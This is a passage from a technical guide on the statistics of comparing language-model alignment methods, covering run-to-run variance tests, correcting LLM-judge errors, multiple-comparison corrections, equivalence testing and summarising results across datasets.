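With one run per method, the 95% interval can't be narrower than about ±4 points, however many prompts the test has, and there is no way to estimate σ. Adding runs on a short test doesn't help much either, since five runs tested on 500 prompts are hardly better than three.

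For a handful of runs, Welch's t-test is a reasonable choice. It divides the difference between the two averages by √(s_A²/S + s_B²/S), where s_A and s_B are the observed standard deviations between runs and S is the number of runs per method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends it, citing a 2018 study by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, who found that the bootstrap gives too many false positives with few seeds. If A leads B by 3 points and each method has a standard deviation of 2 points, the p-value is 0.14 with three runs each and about 0.045 with five.

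This test treats the prompts as fixed, while the paired test treats the checkpoints as fixed, so a claim that one method is better should pass both tests.

### What the judge's errors do

If a judge is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is better, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies to LLM judges the same arithmetic used for an entailment classifier's mistakes. The judge's accuracy may differ depending on which method people prefer, so q₁ is the rate at which it agrees with people when they prefer method A, and q₀ is the rate when they prefer B.

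Shrinking the difference this much greatly reduces statistical power. Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts per win rate because a standard calculation gave an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They don't state the size of that difference, but 200 prompts give about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. A judge that is right 70% of the time, as theirs was, lowers the expected win rate to 54% and the chance of detecting a difference to about 20%. Raising that chance back to 80% would take about 1,230 prompts.

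Their results also suggest that the symmetric-error model is too simple. Under that model, even a method that won every comparison would average 70%, but GRPO reached 75% on Reddit summaries. The excess could be due to chance, or the judge may have been more reliable when one answer was clearly better.

Researchers can undo the shrinkage if they use human labels to estimate q₀ and q₁. They subtract 1 − q₀ from the measured win rate and divide the result by q₀ + q₁ − 1. A measured 54% becomes (0.54 − 0.30)/0.40, or 60% again, but the uncertainty grows. With 200 test prompts and another 200 human-labelled comparisons, the 95% interval around that 60% is about 23 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would give about 7 points either way. This correction is therefore a poor choice with a weak judge, although it can save a lot of labelling with a good one.

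*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem with real win rates. The simple correction produced 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) produced intervals 35 to 44 points wide. PPI starts from the win rate in the human labels and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the labelled and unlabelled prompts.

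Random errors mostly hide differences, but errors that depend on the method being evaluated can reverse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero, because both scored Gemma too low and Qwen too high. Adding more questions would have narrowed the intervals without correcting this bias.

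Correcting both models with the same error rates made the estimates worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. A version of PPI with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals did not contain the true value. On maths, where the true difference was 0.3 points, both judges' scores still showed a significant difference of about 4 points.

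A judge's errors probably differ less between two models trained from the same checkpoint than between Gemma and Qwen. But alignment methods change length, formatting and how readily a model answers, all of which can affect a judge. Researchers should therefore estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for each method. If the estimates clearly differ, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of searching for the correction that gives the best-looking result.

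Published intervals often leave out such errors. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. An interval reported as 7 points either way should then be 12 to 17 points either way. A useful check is to run the whole analysis on two sets of answers from the same model. If it finds significant differences much more than 5% of the time, the analysis has a flaw.

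### Many comparisons

If 19 new methods are all exactly as good as DPO, and each gets an independent test at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four comparisons with DPO have p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all four, so only the first is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125,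 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Bonferroni is easier to explain, but there is little other reason to use it.

Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing eight methods takes seven tests if one of them serves as the baseline for the rest, but 28 if every pair is compared. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library that runs paired tests and corrections, to reanalyse a ranking of nine models on the general-knowledge test MMLU. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Each extra dataset or score multiplies the number of tests, so a study should name its main outcome in advance.

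### When "no significant difference" means "about the same"

A difference can fail to reach significance because it is small or because the study is too small to detect it. ORPO's lead over DPO in Li's 20-variant experiment did not meet the corrected significance threshold, but its uncorrected 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, so the result is hardly evidence that the two methods are equal.

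To show that two methods are about equally good, researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They then check whether a 90% interval lies entirely inside it. (A 90% interval is the right one because it amounts to a 5% test on each side of the margin.) Here are four possible results with a margin of 2 points:

| Difference | 90% interval | Evidence of a difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
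|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | +1.0 to +5.0 | Yes | Not shown |
| +0.5 | −4.0 to +5.0 | No | Not shown |
| +0.5 | −0.8 to +1.8 | No | Yes |
| +1.0 | +0.3 to +1.7 | Yes | Yes |

Many papers report a result like the one in the second row as if it belonged in the third. The last row describes a difference that is probably real but too small to matter. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that fits them.

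A check for harm uses only the lower side of the margin. If a loss of up to 2 points in factual accuracy is acceptable, the lower end of the interval has to stay above −2. If preference training has no real effect on overall accuracy but changes 10% of answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the check needs about 1,550 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. TruthfulQA has 817, so it can't reliably rule out a 2-point loss on its own.

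### Combining datasets

Suppose method A scores 80, 50 and 50 on three datasets, and method B scores 60, 55 and 55.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | **60.0** | 56.7 | A |
| Datasets won | 1 | **2** | B |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 1.67 | **1.33** | B |
| Mean standardised score | −0.33 | **+0.33** | B |

The mean is the right summary if a point is worth the same on every dataset. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, doubts that it usually is, and notes that one outstanding result can offset poor results on other datasets. Comparing methods by wins or ranks avoids this problem because the size of each difference is ignored, so B's 20-point loss on the first dataset counts no more than a loss of a tenth of a point.

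Standardising subtracts each dataset's average from the scores and divides by their standard deviation, so that no dataset dominates just because its scores are more spread out. But the result depends on which other methods are in the study. Adding a weak method C that scores 20, 10 and 10 moves A ahead of B, with average standardised scores of 0.74 and 0.64, although the original scores of A and B haven't changed. Mean ranks can shift in the same way, since adding a method that scores 70, 40 and 40 to the original pair would leave A and B tied at 1.67.

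Here, A is better for someone whose work resembles the first dataset, and B is better for someone whose work resembles the other two, so no summary can settle which method is better overall. Researchers should report the results for each dataset separately and choose how to summarize them before training.

It is also a mistake to count only the wins that are significant on their own dataset, as Demšar shows. If A beats B by a small, non-significant amount on each of ten datasets, this count gives both methods zero wins. But if the methods were equally good, one of them would win all ten only about once in 500 times.

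For a claim about datasets in general, the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of prompts. If two methods are equally good and are compared on only four datasets, one of them will win on all four 12.5% of the time, so even that result isn't significant at the 5% level. With equally good methods, it takes at least six datasets for the chance of one method winning on all of them to fall below 5%.

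Comparing several methods takes even more data. Demšar recommends ranking the methods on each dataset and first using the Friedman test to check whether the mean ranks differ at all. If they do, two methods differ significantly when their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q is a value from a table. For five methods q is 2.728, so with four datasets the critical difference is 2.728 × √(30/24), or about 3.05. The largest possible difference is 4, between a method that always comes first and one that always comes last. A method that ranks 1, 1, 2 and 2 wouldn't differ significantly from one that ranks 5, 5, 4 and 4. Detecting a difference of one whole rank would take 38 datasets.

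An alignment study is unlikely to train every method on 38 datasets, and running 38 benchmarks on models trained on the same dataset is not a substitute. With two to four training datasets, it is better to give an interval for each and say that the lead held on all of them, without claiming that it would hold on others.

Preference and factual accuracy are harder still to combine, because averaging them requires deciding how much weight to give each. A Pareto front avoids that decision by keeping every method except those that another method beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. In the published FactGRPO results, for example, the version trained with the relevance term beat the starting model on both precision and win rate, so the starting model drops out. Both trained versions stay, because the one without the term had precision 1.6 points higher but a win rate 10.9 points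 lower. Choosing between them still requires deciding which difference matters more.

A method can also be on the front by chance, especially when several methods have similar scores. Recomputing the front for each bootstrap sample of prompts, and for each training run, shows how often each method stays on it.
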